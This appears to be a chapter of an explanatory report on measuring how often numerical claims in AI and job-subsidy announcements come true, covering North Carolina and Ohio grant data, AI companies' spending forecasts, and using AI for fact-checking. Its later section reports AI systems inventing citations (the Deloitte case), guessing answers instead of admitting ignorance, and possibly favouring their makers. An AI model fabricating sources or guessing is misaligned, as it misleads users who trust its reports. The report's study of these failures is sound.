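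Most AI announcements are about the future, which fact-checkers say they avoid. RJI, a journalism institute in Missouri, interviewed editors at PolitiFact, FactCheck.org and the Washington Post and concluded that predictions are unsuitable for fact-checking. The political scientists Uscinski and Butler complained in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (2013) that fact-checkers rate predictions anyway, and give a single verdict to statements containing several facts. Michelle Amazeen's reply, *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015), argued that Uscinski and Butler had drawn on organisations that seldom check facts, and so had repeated the selection error they were criticising. Both complaints apply to AI announcements, whether or not they were fair to fact-checkers. A single verdict on the British headline of January 2025, for example, would have covered a pledge, a forecast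 and a causal claim.

### 100 claims

Suppose a researcher lists 100 numerical claims from AI announcements. Forty are about dates that haven't arrived yet, and another 25 can't be checked. The researcher can resolve the other 35, meaning that the evidence is good enough to call each one accurate or inaccurate, and finds that 14 are accurate.

Rate among resolved claims = 14 ÷ 35 = 40%

Lowest possible rate for all claims = 14 ÷ 100 = 14%

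Highest possible rate for all claims = (14 + 65) ÷ 100 = 79%

The lowest figure is the success rate if all 65 unresolved claims are false, and the highest is the rate if they are all true. The 40% applies to the whole list only if the unresolved claims are true at the same rate as the resolved ones, which is unlikely. A publisher with good evidence has a reason to release it, so the uncheckable claims may be worse than average. The claims not yet due may be better than average, because a ten-year project can be cancelled in its first year but needs all ten to succeed.

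The range from 14% to 79% comes from the unresolved claims and is not a margin of error. If the 35 resolved claims were a random sample from a very long list, the margin of error would run from about 26% to 56%, and a larger sample would narrow it. Adding claims to the list will narrow the 14% to 79% range only if the researcher can resolve a larger share of them. If 30 of the 40 later fall due and 18 prove accurate, 32 of the 65 resolved claims will be accurate, a rate of 49%, and the possible range for the whole list will be 32% to 67%.

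The calculation also needs a rule for whether a verdict of "accurate but misleading" counts as a success. If five of the original 14 were misleading, the rate is 40% with them and 26% without them.

### North Carolina's job grants

Since 2003, North Carolina has paid companies that create jobs a share of the income tax withheld from their new workers' pay. The North Carolina Department of Commerce's *Economic Development Grant Report* (2024) covers all 426 grants awarded up to June 2024, including the failures.

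| Status | Grants | Jobs required | Jobs created |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | 50 | 14,967 | 19,172 |
| Terminated after some payment | 96 | 31,422 | 17,907 |
| Terminated before any payment | 91 | 31,707 | 2,298 |
| Withdrawn by the company | 16 | 3,140 | no figure |
| Still active | 173 | 63,788 | 26,261 |

Of the 253 grants that had ended, companies completed 50, or 20%. For all 426 grants, the final rate could range from 12% to 52%, depending on how many of the active ones companies complete.

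*Job Announcements Aren't Jobs*, from the John Locke Foundation, a free-market think tank that opposes the grants, updated the count to 449 grants and reported an "81.6% failure rate" among those that had ended. The arithmetic is right, but counting only ended grants is unfair to the programme. A grant lasts more than ten years on average, and a company can drop out in its second year, so failures are counted long before successes. The number of grants awarded each year has also been rising, which makes this bias worse.

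The foundation's own averages allow a fairer estimate, since they imply that the state had awarded about 200 grants by mid-2015. Nearly all the 50 completed grants must be among those 200, so about a quarter of the older grants have succeeded, and a few more may still do so.

Counting jobs gives a higher rate. The grants that had ended required about 81,200 jobs, and the companies created about 39,400, or 48%. A company that created 300 of 500 promised jobs is a failure in the first count but a 60% success in this one. The 48% may overstate how much of their original projections the companies met. Officials often set the required number 10% below the company's own projection, according to the North Carolina Department of Commerce's *Job Development Investment Grant 2025 Annual Report*.

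That annual report also shows that in 2025 the state paid 75.7% of the maximum for companies with certified results, a third figure that leaves out every terminated or withdrawn grant. A supporter of the programme could therefore quote 76%, an opponent 20%, and a researcher 48%.

A single company can also determine a year's success rate. Axios' *A record year for jobs announcements in North Carolina* (2025) reported more than 23,000 promised jobs before the year had ended. The final total was 24,514, including 14,564 promised by the aircraft developer JetZero. If JetZero fails and the other 23 companies that won grants that year keep their promises, the success rate will be 96% by company and 41% by jobs.

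### Ohio's thresholds

Ohio's auditor reviews the state's economic development awards as they close. The Ohio Auditor of State's *Report Shows Lack of Compliance Among Companies that Received State Loans* (2025) announced that 39 of 60 companies had missed their commitments on jobs or payroll. The full audit, the Ohio Auditor of State's *Independent Accountant's Report on Applying Agreed-Upon Procedures*, has a percentage for each company, so anyone can recalculate the rate with a different threshold. For the 55 companies with tax credits, the results are:

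| Threshold for success | Companies | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All the promised jobs and all the promised payroll | 19 | 35% |
| All the promised jobs | 21 | 38% |
| At least 90% of the jobs | 26 | 47% |
| At least 80% of the jobs | 31 | 56% |
| At least half of the jobs | 41 | 75% |

Older Ohio reports showed much higher compliance under looser rules. In 2017 the state's attorney general found 213 of 272 awards, or 78.3%, in "substantial compliance", according to JD Supra, a legal news site. The Ohio Attorney General's *2020 Economic Development Accountability Report* (2021) reported 98 of 149, or 66%. In February 2020 the Associated Press (2020) reported that Dave Yost, the attorney general, had complained that the development agency changed grant terms afterwards so that recipients complied, and required companies to meet only 90% of their commitments. The fall from 78% to 35% is therefore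 weak evidence that Ohio's companies became less reliable.

Even the outcomes are uncertain, because the companies report their own results. The auditors asked for documents supporting the results of 14 of the tax credits. The documents agreed with the companies' figures for eight credits but not for four, and two companies supplied nothing. One of those two, Findlay Machine & Tool, had reported reaching 458% of its job target, the highest figure on the list.

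The audit can also undercount jobs. It recorded none for the online pharmacy Truepill, which had promised 120. A spokesman for the company that now owns Truepill told Signal Ohio that it had added more than 80 jobs in the Cincinnati area and was contacting the state to correct the record (*Most job creation tax credits failed to create Ohio jobs as promised*). The development department defended the credit by saying that it is a percentage of new payroll, so a company that creates no jobs receives nothing. That protects taxpayers from paying for missing jobs, but it doesn't make the announced number accurate.

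### Studies of larger groups

Economists have found better results on average. Slattery and Zidar (2020) studied large American subsidy deals and reported an average subsidy of $178 million for 1,500 promised jobs. They found that employment in the project's industry rose by about 1,500 more in the winning places than in the runners-up.

This is the best evidence here that job promises can come true, because it includes a comparison group. It doesn't give a success rate, though, because the average would be 1,500 even if half the companies created no jobs and the other half created 3,000 each. The increase also covers the whole local industry, so some of the jobs may be at other firms. Slattery and Zidar found no strong evidence that the subsidies raised wider economic growth.

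Large promises seem more likely to fall short. Jones and Wren (2004), in *Do Inward Investors Achieve their Job Targets?*, studied new foreign-owned plants in north-east England, the region that includes Cambois, from 1985 to 1998. The plants met their job targets on average, but the larger ones fell short, and Jones and Wren suggested that those companies may have deliberately overstated their plans. Subsidies may encourage overstatement. Gabe and Kraybill (2002), in *The Effect of State Economic Development Incentives on Employment Growth of Establishments*, compared announced with actual growth at 366 Ohio businesses that had launched expansions. Incentives substantially raised announced growth but had little or even a negative effect on actual growth.

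Foreign investment pledges are harder to trace to actual spending. CBS News reported that foreign companies pledged to invest more than $270 billion in the United States from January to October 2025, over twice the amount pledged in the same months under Biden. Since recorded investment was flat in the first half of 2025, the comparison shows only that pledges rose before spending did. Calculating a completion rate would require listing the projects and checking each one several years later.

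People often cite two failures in place of that missing rate. In 2017 the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn promised 13,000 jobs and $10 billion for a factory in Wisconsin, and in 2021 it agreed to a new contract for 1,454 jobs and $672 million. The Saudi pledge of 2017 to buy $400 billion of American goods also fell far short, as described earlier. Both show how far a large promise can fall short, but people remember them because they failed. Toyota's battery plant in North Carolina, which Axios reported was up and running, is cited less often.

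### Companies that spend more than they forecast

The largest AI companies have recently made the opposite error. Fortune (2025) reported in February that Alphabet, Google's parent, expected to invest about $75 billion that year. It spent $91 billion, 21% more, according to Constellation Research's *Alphabet plots massive CapEx increase for 2026*.

Meta raised its 2025 forecast to between $70 billion and $72 billion that autumn, according to Earnings Whispers. Meta (2026) reported a final figure of $72.22 billion. This forecast was much easier to get right than Alphabet's, because Meta made it with only weeks of the year left. A fair test would use the first forecast for each year.

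The same thing is happening in 2026. In an investor's blog post, *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) compared the companies' forecasts through the year, in billions of dollars.

| Company | January 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | over 140 (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 170 |
| Total | over 640 | 720–740 |

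The four companies had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September, including over $210 billion in the third quarter. If they spend the same amount in the fourth quarter as in the third, the total will be about $725 billion, 13% above the January figure.

So these four companies did spend what they announced, contrary to critics who say AI companies never do. But spending of $91 billion makes a forecast of "approximately $75 billion" accurate only if the forecast is treated as a minimum rather than an estimate. Higher spending may also buy no extra capacity if chip prices have risen.

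### Do these rates apply to AI?

The four companies' forecasts are poor evidence about most AI pledges. Each covers one year and the whole world, and the finance chief who gives it to investors has already placed many of the orders. A ten-year pledge to build in South Wales has none of those advantages, and neither does a pledge from a start-up that still has to find the money, as Media Stream AI did in Salford. Even Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion between July and October because other companies were late in delivering capacity.

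A project can also exceed its promised spending and still fall short of its jobs forecast. A company could spend 20% more on chips than it promised but employ 100 people at a site where a minister had forecast thousands.

The American job subsidies also differ from AI announcements. The state signs a contract with a minimum number of jobs and pays only when the company reports them, so the company has a reason to keep its promise and document it. Most British AI job forecasts are not backed by such a contract. But demand for computing has grown much faster than demand for most of the products that Ohio subsidises, which makes the data centres more likely to open.

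Applying North Carolina's 20% or 48% to AI would therefore be a mistake. The findings on size are more likely to apply, because developers of large data centres have the same reasons to overstate jobs as the companies behind the larger plants in north-east England.

### A tracker that could give a rate

A researcher could start with every AI announcement the British government published in 2025 that contained a number, whether or not it looked suspicious. Each number would get its own entry, but repeated announcements of one site would share an entry. If the list were too long, the researcher could check a random sample. Greene and colleagues recommended that fact-checkers do this and publish the claims they considered and their criteria for choosing.

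The rules for judging each claim have to come before the results, to prevent the kind of adjustment that Yost complained about in Ohio. For four claims already described, they might be:

| Claim | Record | Date of verdict | Accurate if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nscale's Loughton site will be running by the end of 2026 | site visit, power connection | 31 December 2026 | customers' computers are running there |
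| Kyndryl will create up to 1,000 jobs in Liverpool | staff numbers from the company, checked against its accounts | February 2028 | at least 900 new posts exist |
| The South Wales zone will create more than 5,000 jobs over a decade | employers' staff counts and builders' records | November 2035 | at least 5,000 people hold the kinds of job the government included |
| Companies have pledged £68 billion | the government's list of pledges | now | the list adds up to £68 billion, with no site counted twice |

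Some of these choices are debatable. For example, using 900 for Kyndryl means treating "up to 1,000" as an estimate, not a maximum. Critics can object to the rule now, before anyone knows whom it will help. The tracker should also publish the percentage achieved, as Ohio's auditor does, so readers can apply their own threshold.

Two people should then rate each claim without seeing the other's verdict. Raw agreement between them can be deceptive. Suppose each rater calls 80 of 100 claims inaccurate and 20 accurate. If they did this at random, they would agree on about 68 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agree on 84, they have achieved half of the possible improvement over chance:

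(0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

That is only moderate agreement, which would suggest that the rules are unclear. High agreement wouldn't prove the verdicts right either. *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)* (Uscinski, 2015) points out that fact-checkers may agree because they share the same biases. The raters should therefore publish their evidence. Having a second person check the work also helps with simple mistakes. For example, North Carolina's 2025 report gives that year's promised jobs as 25,514 in the text, but the companies in its table add up to 24,514.

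The tracker would give each claimant a month to reply and print the reply beside the verdict. Truepill's 80 jobs might then have appeared next to the zero, with a note on whether they met the terms of the credit. Every published rate should come with its lowest and highest possible values and separate figures for jobs, money and buildings.

No existing AI tracker does all this. Sightline's 110 projects due in 2025 are close to a fixed group, but the company sells the data and assesses only their opening dates. Epoch AI publishes its methods but leaves out most planned sites that never start. The British government's dashboard covers all 50 recommendations, but the government is assessing its own progress. Ohio's audit comes closest because its auditors list every award that closed in the year and have checked what the state did about earlier failures. However, it doesn't print the companies'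 replies, and it covers only projects with a state award.

The workload is manageable. If two raters each spent three hours on each of 200 claims, a tracker would need 1,200 hours, or about eight months of one person's time, spread over several years as the claims fell due.

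## Can AI systems do the checking, and how do they mislead?

The tracker described above would take about 1,200 hours, mostly for finding documents and copying out figures. AI systems can now do much of that work. But they can count copies of the same story as separate evidence, and some guess when they lack an answer, so a person still has to check part of their output.

### An automated check, step by step

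An automated check follows much the same order as the manual procedure. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, does most of the reading and writing, a search engine finds the pages, and ordinary software does the sums. The January 2025 line about "£14 billion and 13,250 jobs" is a good test case.

1. **Find the claim.** The model reads the press release and lists every sentence that contains a number.
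2. **Split it into parts.** This line has two quantities (money and jobs), a group of firms, and a status, "committed".
3. **Search for evidence.** The program looks for statements from Vantage, Nscale and Kyndryl, and for records that those firms don't control.
4. **Extract and convert the numbers.** Nscale's $2.5 billion becomes about £2 billion. The jobs are 11,500, 750 and "up to 1,000".
5. **Compare.** The money comes to £14 billion and the jobs to 13,250.
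6. **Write a verdict.**

Both totals match, so a program could easily write "supported" at step 6. But it would have confirmed only that officials added correctly, because the government took the numbers from the firms' statements. A better search at step 3 would also find the council's planning report on Bridgend, which gives a figure of 3,315 jobs and notes that the construction jobs end when the builders leave.

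*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) classes such mistakes as errors of retrieval, search control or judgement. The Bridgend omission presumably falls under retrieval or search control, since the program either missed the planning report or stopped looking too early.

*The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) points out that counter-evidence may not exist for a false claim. Before April 2026, a program checking Media Stream AI's Salford data centre would probably have found the company's website and two directories that agreed with it. The evidence against the claim came from a reporter who visited the building and from Lenovo's answer to a question.

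### Results on numerical claims

Researchers compare checking systems in shared tasks, competitions in which every team works on the same claims. One of the best known, AVeriTeC, uses 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had already investigated. A system has to label each claim as supported, refuted, lacking enough evidence, or resting on conflicting or cherry-picked evidence.

AI systems check claims much more accurately when they can find evidence. *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly judged 53.2% of a set of AVeriTeC claims without evidence. InFact, a system built on the same model, searched a store of saved web pages and reached 72.4%, about 19 points higher. HerO, which also had evidence but used an open model from Meta, reached 75.2%, less than three points above InFact.

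In the competition, a correct verdict counts only if the system has also found enough of the right evidence, so a lucky guess normally scores nothing. *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025) explains that in 2025 the organisers began scoring the evidence with a language model instead of a measure of matching words. They also limited teams to freely downloadable models, a modest graphics card and one minute per claim. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) notes that stronger systems exist outside those limits. A 2026 successor, described in *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026), moved on to claims that combine pictures and words.

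The other main competition, CheckThat!, has a task on numbers and dates. For 2026, Struß and colleagues supplied 8,000 claims in English, 3,260 in Arabic and 2,808 in Spanish. For each claim, an older OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, had written 20 lines of reasoning, and each team's program had to pick the best of them and label the claim true, false or conflicting. The organisers chose numbers because earlier research had found them harder for language models to verify than other claims, and because a number makes a false statement more believable.

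*DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (Sinha and Shrestha, 2026) describes one entry, measured with F1, a score out of 100 that is high only if a program finds most of the claims that deserve a label and is usually right when it applies that label. The main system averaged 58.98 in English across the three labels but scored only 12.74 for "conflicting", so it must have averaged about 82 for "true" and "false". A simpler system scored 18.02 for "conflicting", which is the label closest to "accurate but misleading", the verdict that many AI announcements deserve.

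Splitting the claims into parts lowered the average to 55.79. Sinha and Shrestha concluded that splitting adds noise, but the drop may come from their training method, which gave each part the verdict of the whole claim. If "the firm spent £14 billion and created 13,250 jobs" was false only because of the jobs, the program was also trained to treat the £14 billion as false. A person who splits a claim would give each part its own verdict.

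These results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026, because Sinha and Shrestha built their system on a small open model and the AVeriTeC figures come from 2024 models. The claims also come from fact-checking websites, so somebody had already found the evidence for each one, which makes them easier to check than a new press release.

### Reading long documents

More recent tests measure whether models get every detail right in a long document, which this work constantly requires. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark called GDP.pdf, with 100 professional documents totalling 4,592 pages. Graders use 1,275 criteria written by experts, and a model passes a task only if it meets every criterion for it. In September 2026 the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 33.2% of the tasks, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

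The model could fail two-thirds of the tasks and still get most of the details right. If each document has one task, a task has about 13 criteria. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time would pass all 13 on about a third of the tasks (0.92¹³ ≈ 0.34). At that rate, a checker who asks for one figure from a planning report will usually get the right one, but a table of 13 figures will usually contain a mistake.

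A higher effort setting, which makes a model work longer on each task, doesn't always help. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that Neon scored 33.4% at high effort and 28.0% at the next setting up.

Language models have been weaker at writing up the result. Struß and colleagues reported that fact-checking articles by language models were considerably worse than those by experts, mainly because the models failed to build a coherent argument from the evidence. That finding predates the latest models, and Struß and colleagues have now made article-writing a separate CheckThat! task.

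### What fact-checkers still do by hand

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact uses its own AI tools to scan news and social media for claims and to spot repeats of claims it has already checked. Its staff choose what to investigate and write the verdicts.

Full Fact also tests AI systems built by others. For its first report on leading chatbots, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity asked them the same questions every day for ten weeks. Staff then scored the answers to 22 of the questions by hand against answers they had prepared. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But some chatbots gave outdated figures as current, and several applied rules from one part of the United Kingdom to all of it.

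Both errors would matter when checking AI announcements. A chatbot working from old information might still name Microsoft as the customer for Nscale's Loughton site months after Microsoft withdrew. A chatbot that confuses England with the United Kingdom could misread the government's figure for AI-assisted X-rays.

The broadcaster DW found similar errors in an earlier study by 22 media organisations. It judged that 53% of the answers to its own questions had significant problems, and reported that one assistant named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had replaced him. The study tested 2025 assistants, so the 53% is out of date, but old information is still a problem in Full Fact's newer test.

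### Planning files and changed wording

AI systems are particularly well suited to two tasks. The first is reading files in bulk. A researcher who needs 20 minutes to find the number of permanent staff in each of 3,000 planning documents would spend 1,000 hours on them. A keyword search for "jobs" would miss many of the figures, because a developer may list them as "staff per shift" in a traffic study or "FTE" in an economic statement. A language model can recognise all of these.

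The researcher should ask the model to give the exact sentence and page number for each figure. An ordinary text search can quickly confirm that the sentence is in the file, which catches invented quotations. It won't catch a model that copies a real sentence about builders and reports them as permanent staff.

The second job is comparing versions of a page. Media Stream AI reworded its achievements as targets after reporters asked about them, and a program that saved the site every day would have recorded the change. Ordinary software can list every altered word. A language model can help sort the list, since a redesigned website may produce thousands of trivial changes and only one in which "will create" has become "could support". A person then reads the few dozen changes it flags as important.

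### Invented sources

The best-documented case of AI inventing evidence in a government report comes from Australia. In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations commissioned the consultancy Deloitte to review the system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher, noticed that some of its sources didn't seem to exist and alerted journalists.

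Emails the department released under freedom of information law list the problems a journalist raised with it. Deloitte had cited two works by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. One of them was cited on five different pages. An article attributed to Carolyn Adams also seemed not to exist. Deloitte had cited a real article by Terry Carney under the wrong title and used it to support a point about software design, although the article is about conditions on welfare payments. Fortune reported that Deloitte had also included a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment.

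Deloitte told Australia's finance department that its staff had used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that the tools had probably contributed to the errors. The employment department had agreed to AI being used only for analysing computer code. Its deputy secretary, Tania Rishniw, wrote that Deloitte had never told the department that AI was the cause, and asked it to return the final payment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of a contract worth roughly A$440,000. Deloitte's chief executive in Australia apologised in October and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed", according to Deloitte's letter (2025).

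Deloitte maintained that the errors didn't affect its findings. That may be right for the parts based on its analysis of the code, which didn't depend on law textbooks. But Rudge objected that the corrected version replaced single fake references with five or more new ones, according to *Deloitte to Compensate Albanese Government After Employing AI in $440,000 Report*, a republished news story. If a claim had really come from one source, correcting it should have taken one reference.

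The corrected version also shows why it is worth comparing documents instead of trusting the publisher's summary of the changes. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) described the changes on its website as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". But Deloitte's letter to the department also lists a rewritten summary of the court case, wording edits throughout, and a new statement in the methodology about the firm's use of AI.

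Deloitte had a second case within months. In November 2025, Fortune reported that a million-dollar report the firm had written for a government in Canada contained invented research.

Software can do part of the checking by looking up each reference in a library catalogue, which would have exposed Crawford's non-existent works in seconds. A looser search might have passed the Carney article, because the journal, year and author were real. Somebody had to read the article to catch that error.

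### Guessing instead of leaving a blank

A model can also invent a number. Artificial Analysis measures this with a test of 3,000 factual questions on subjects such as business, law and health. It calculates what it calls the hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate therefore covers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly, and measures how often it guessed instead of admitting it had no answer. In October 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). In November OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra reached 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence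 Index* (2026).

This does not mean that 59% of Astra's answers were wrong. Artificial Analysis also publishes each model's net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Together with the other published figures, this score is enough to work out roughly what happens to 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
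| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% |

(The last row's rate and the Opus row's counts are calculated from the published scores, and rounding accounts for the missing question.)

Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it gets more questions right. A low rate also doesn't show that a model has much knowledge, since LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, scores 8%.

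Argon is safer for a checker if nobody will verify the answers, but Fable saves more work if somebody will verify all of them anyway. Out of 100 questions, Argon would leave 50 for a person to look up and get two of the other 50 wrong. Fable would leave only nine, but it would get 12 of the other 91 wrong, with nothing to distinguish those answers from the correct ones.

The test measures what models can recall, and a model given the right document should guess much less. Guessing is most dangerous when no such document exists. If asked how many permanent staff work at a 100 MW data centre whose owner has never published the number, a model might answer "about 120". A reader would have no reason to doubt that figure, because such a site probably has 100 to 200 staff. A checker should tell the model to write "not found" when it has no source, and should reject any figure that comes without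 one.

### Many pages, one source

A program that checks a claim by counting the web pages that repeat it will often find confirmation, because many pages are copies. Some of this copying is now automatic. According to a note on Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*, an AI assistant drafted the article from the announcement and an editor checked it. The headline is harsher than Full Fact's own summary, which described a mixed picture. Machine-written summaries of the Guardian's March 2026 investigation into British data centres spread in much the same way.

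Suppose a program is checking whether a government contract backs Nscale's pledge. It finds the Guardian's article and four summaries of it, all reporting that there is no contract. The program starts with even odds that there is no contract and triples them for each page. If the five reports were independent, the odds would rise to 243 to 1, a probability of 99.6%. But the four summaries add nothing, because their writers did no reporting of their own, so the correct odds are 3 to 1, or 75%.

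The same arithmetic would have strengthened the claim that half of America's data centres were cancelled, because many of the articles that repeated it traced back to a single forecast by Sightline.

Copying can also introduce new errors. Fortune gave the length of the Deloitte report as 237 pages, while *Deloitte to Repay Final Instalment Over AI Errors*, on a news-summary site, gives 273. One of them probably swapped two digits. A person would check the report's last page, but a program that went with the majority would choose whichever figure more sites had copied.

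A better program would group pages by origin before counting them. Pages that share quotations, link to the same article or appear within hours of each other may have a common source. A shared mistake is the strongest sign, because two writers working separately are unlikely to swap the same digits. The program should then report how many origins it found and whether any of them is a record that the claimant doesn't control.

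Publishing a correction doesn't reliably stop AI models from giving misinformation. Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake images and false claims circulating online, and more than one gave misinformation both before and after Full Fact published its checks.

### Judging the maker's claims

Readers may also use a company's model to check that company's own announcements. They can ask Google's Gemini whether the median Gemini prompt uses 0.24 watt-hours, or Microsoft's Copilot whether Copilot saves civil servants 26 minutes a day. The company chose the model's training data and may also run the search engine that supplies its evidence. The model could favor the company without anyone intending it, for instance if its training data included many of the company's press releases. It could also be biased against the company if developers trained it to be especially careful when discussing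 its maker.

Full Fact argues that AI companies shouldn't evaluate their own systems. It cites the head of Microsoft's AI division, who told the BBC that independent auditors should not be embedded within the companies. But Full Fact's benchmark can't show whether chatbots favour their makers, because none of its five criteria (factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility) measures this.

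It would be fairly cheap to test whether models judge their own makers' announcements differently. A researcher could collect 200 announcements, with the evidence for and against each one, and give every model two copies of each file. The copies would be identical except that one would name the model's maker as the company and the other would name a rival. The model would have no web access, so it couldn't look up the real name.

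If the verdicts differ in 40 of the 200 pairs, an unbiased model should favour its maker in about 20 of them. If the model being tested favoured its maker in 30 and the rival in 10, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about once in 450 tests. A researcher could also repeat the test on several companies' models to see whether only some are biased.

Until someone publishes such a test, a checker can remove the names from the file and have a different company's model judge the claim. This is only a partial remedy, because two models may rely on the same web pages, and every AI company gains if the public believes that AI creates jobs and cuts emissions.

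### Which outputs a person must verify

Nobody can check everything a program produces, or there would be no point in using it. But some outputs need a person every time:

- **Any number that will be published.** Open the source and read the whole paragraph around the figure, including the footnotes.
- **Any reference.** Confirm that the work exists and that it supports the sentence it is attached to.
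- **Any finding that a named company or person was wrong.** Send it to them with the documents and ask for a reply.
- **Any "no record found" that an argument depends on.** Repeat the search by hand, and phone the body that would hold the record.
- **Any claim on which two runs of the program disagree.** Agreement between runs is much weaker evidence, since the same model can make the same mistake twice.
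- **Any verdict on the company that made the model.**

For everything else, checking a random sample is enough. The sample has to include documents in which the program found nothing, because that is where its omissions are. In the planning example, suppose the program reports a staff figure in 200 of the 3,000 documents and nothing in the other 2,800. The researcher reads all 200 and finds that 190 are right, then reads a random 300 of the 2,800 and finds three with a figure the program missed.

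Three in 300 is 1%, which suggests about 28 missed figures in all, so the program found about 190 of 218, or 87%. Because the sample is small, the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 81, which would put the share found between 70% and 97%. At 20 minutes a document, the researcher has spent about 167 hours instead of 1,000.

Even if the 300 had contained no missed figures, the researcher couldn't conclude that the program had missed none. When a sample contains no errors, dividing three by the sample size gives a rough upper limit on the true error rate. Here, the rate is probably below 1%, which could still mean up to 28 missed documents.

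Human reviewers make mistakes too, especially when the program's answer is already on the screen, so they should write down their own figure before they see the program's. Planting known errors helps estimate how many they miss. If a colleague secretly alters 20 of the program's figures and the reviewer catches only 15, the reviewer is missing about a quarter of the errors. Finding 30 genuine errors would then suggest there are about 40 in total.

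Each new version of a model needs a new sample, because an upgrade can make it worse at a particular skill. When OpenAI replaced GPT-6.1 Sol with GPT-6.2 Sol, the new model scored higher on Artificial Analysis's overall index but 14 points lower on a test of answering questions about software, where it was more likely to leave out key facts.
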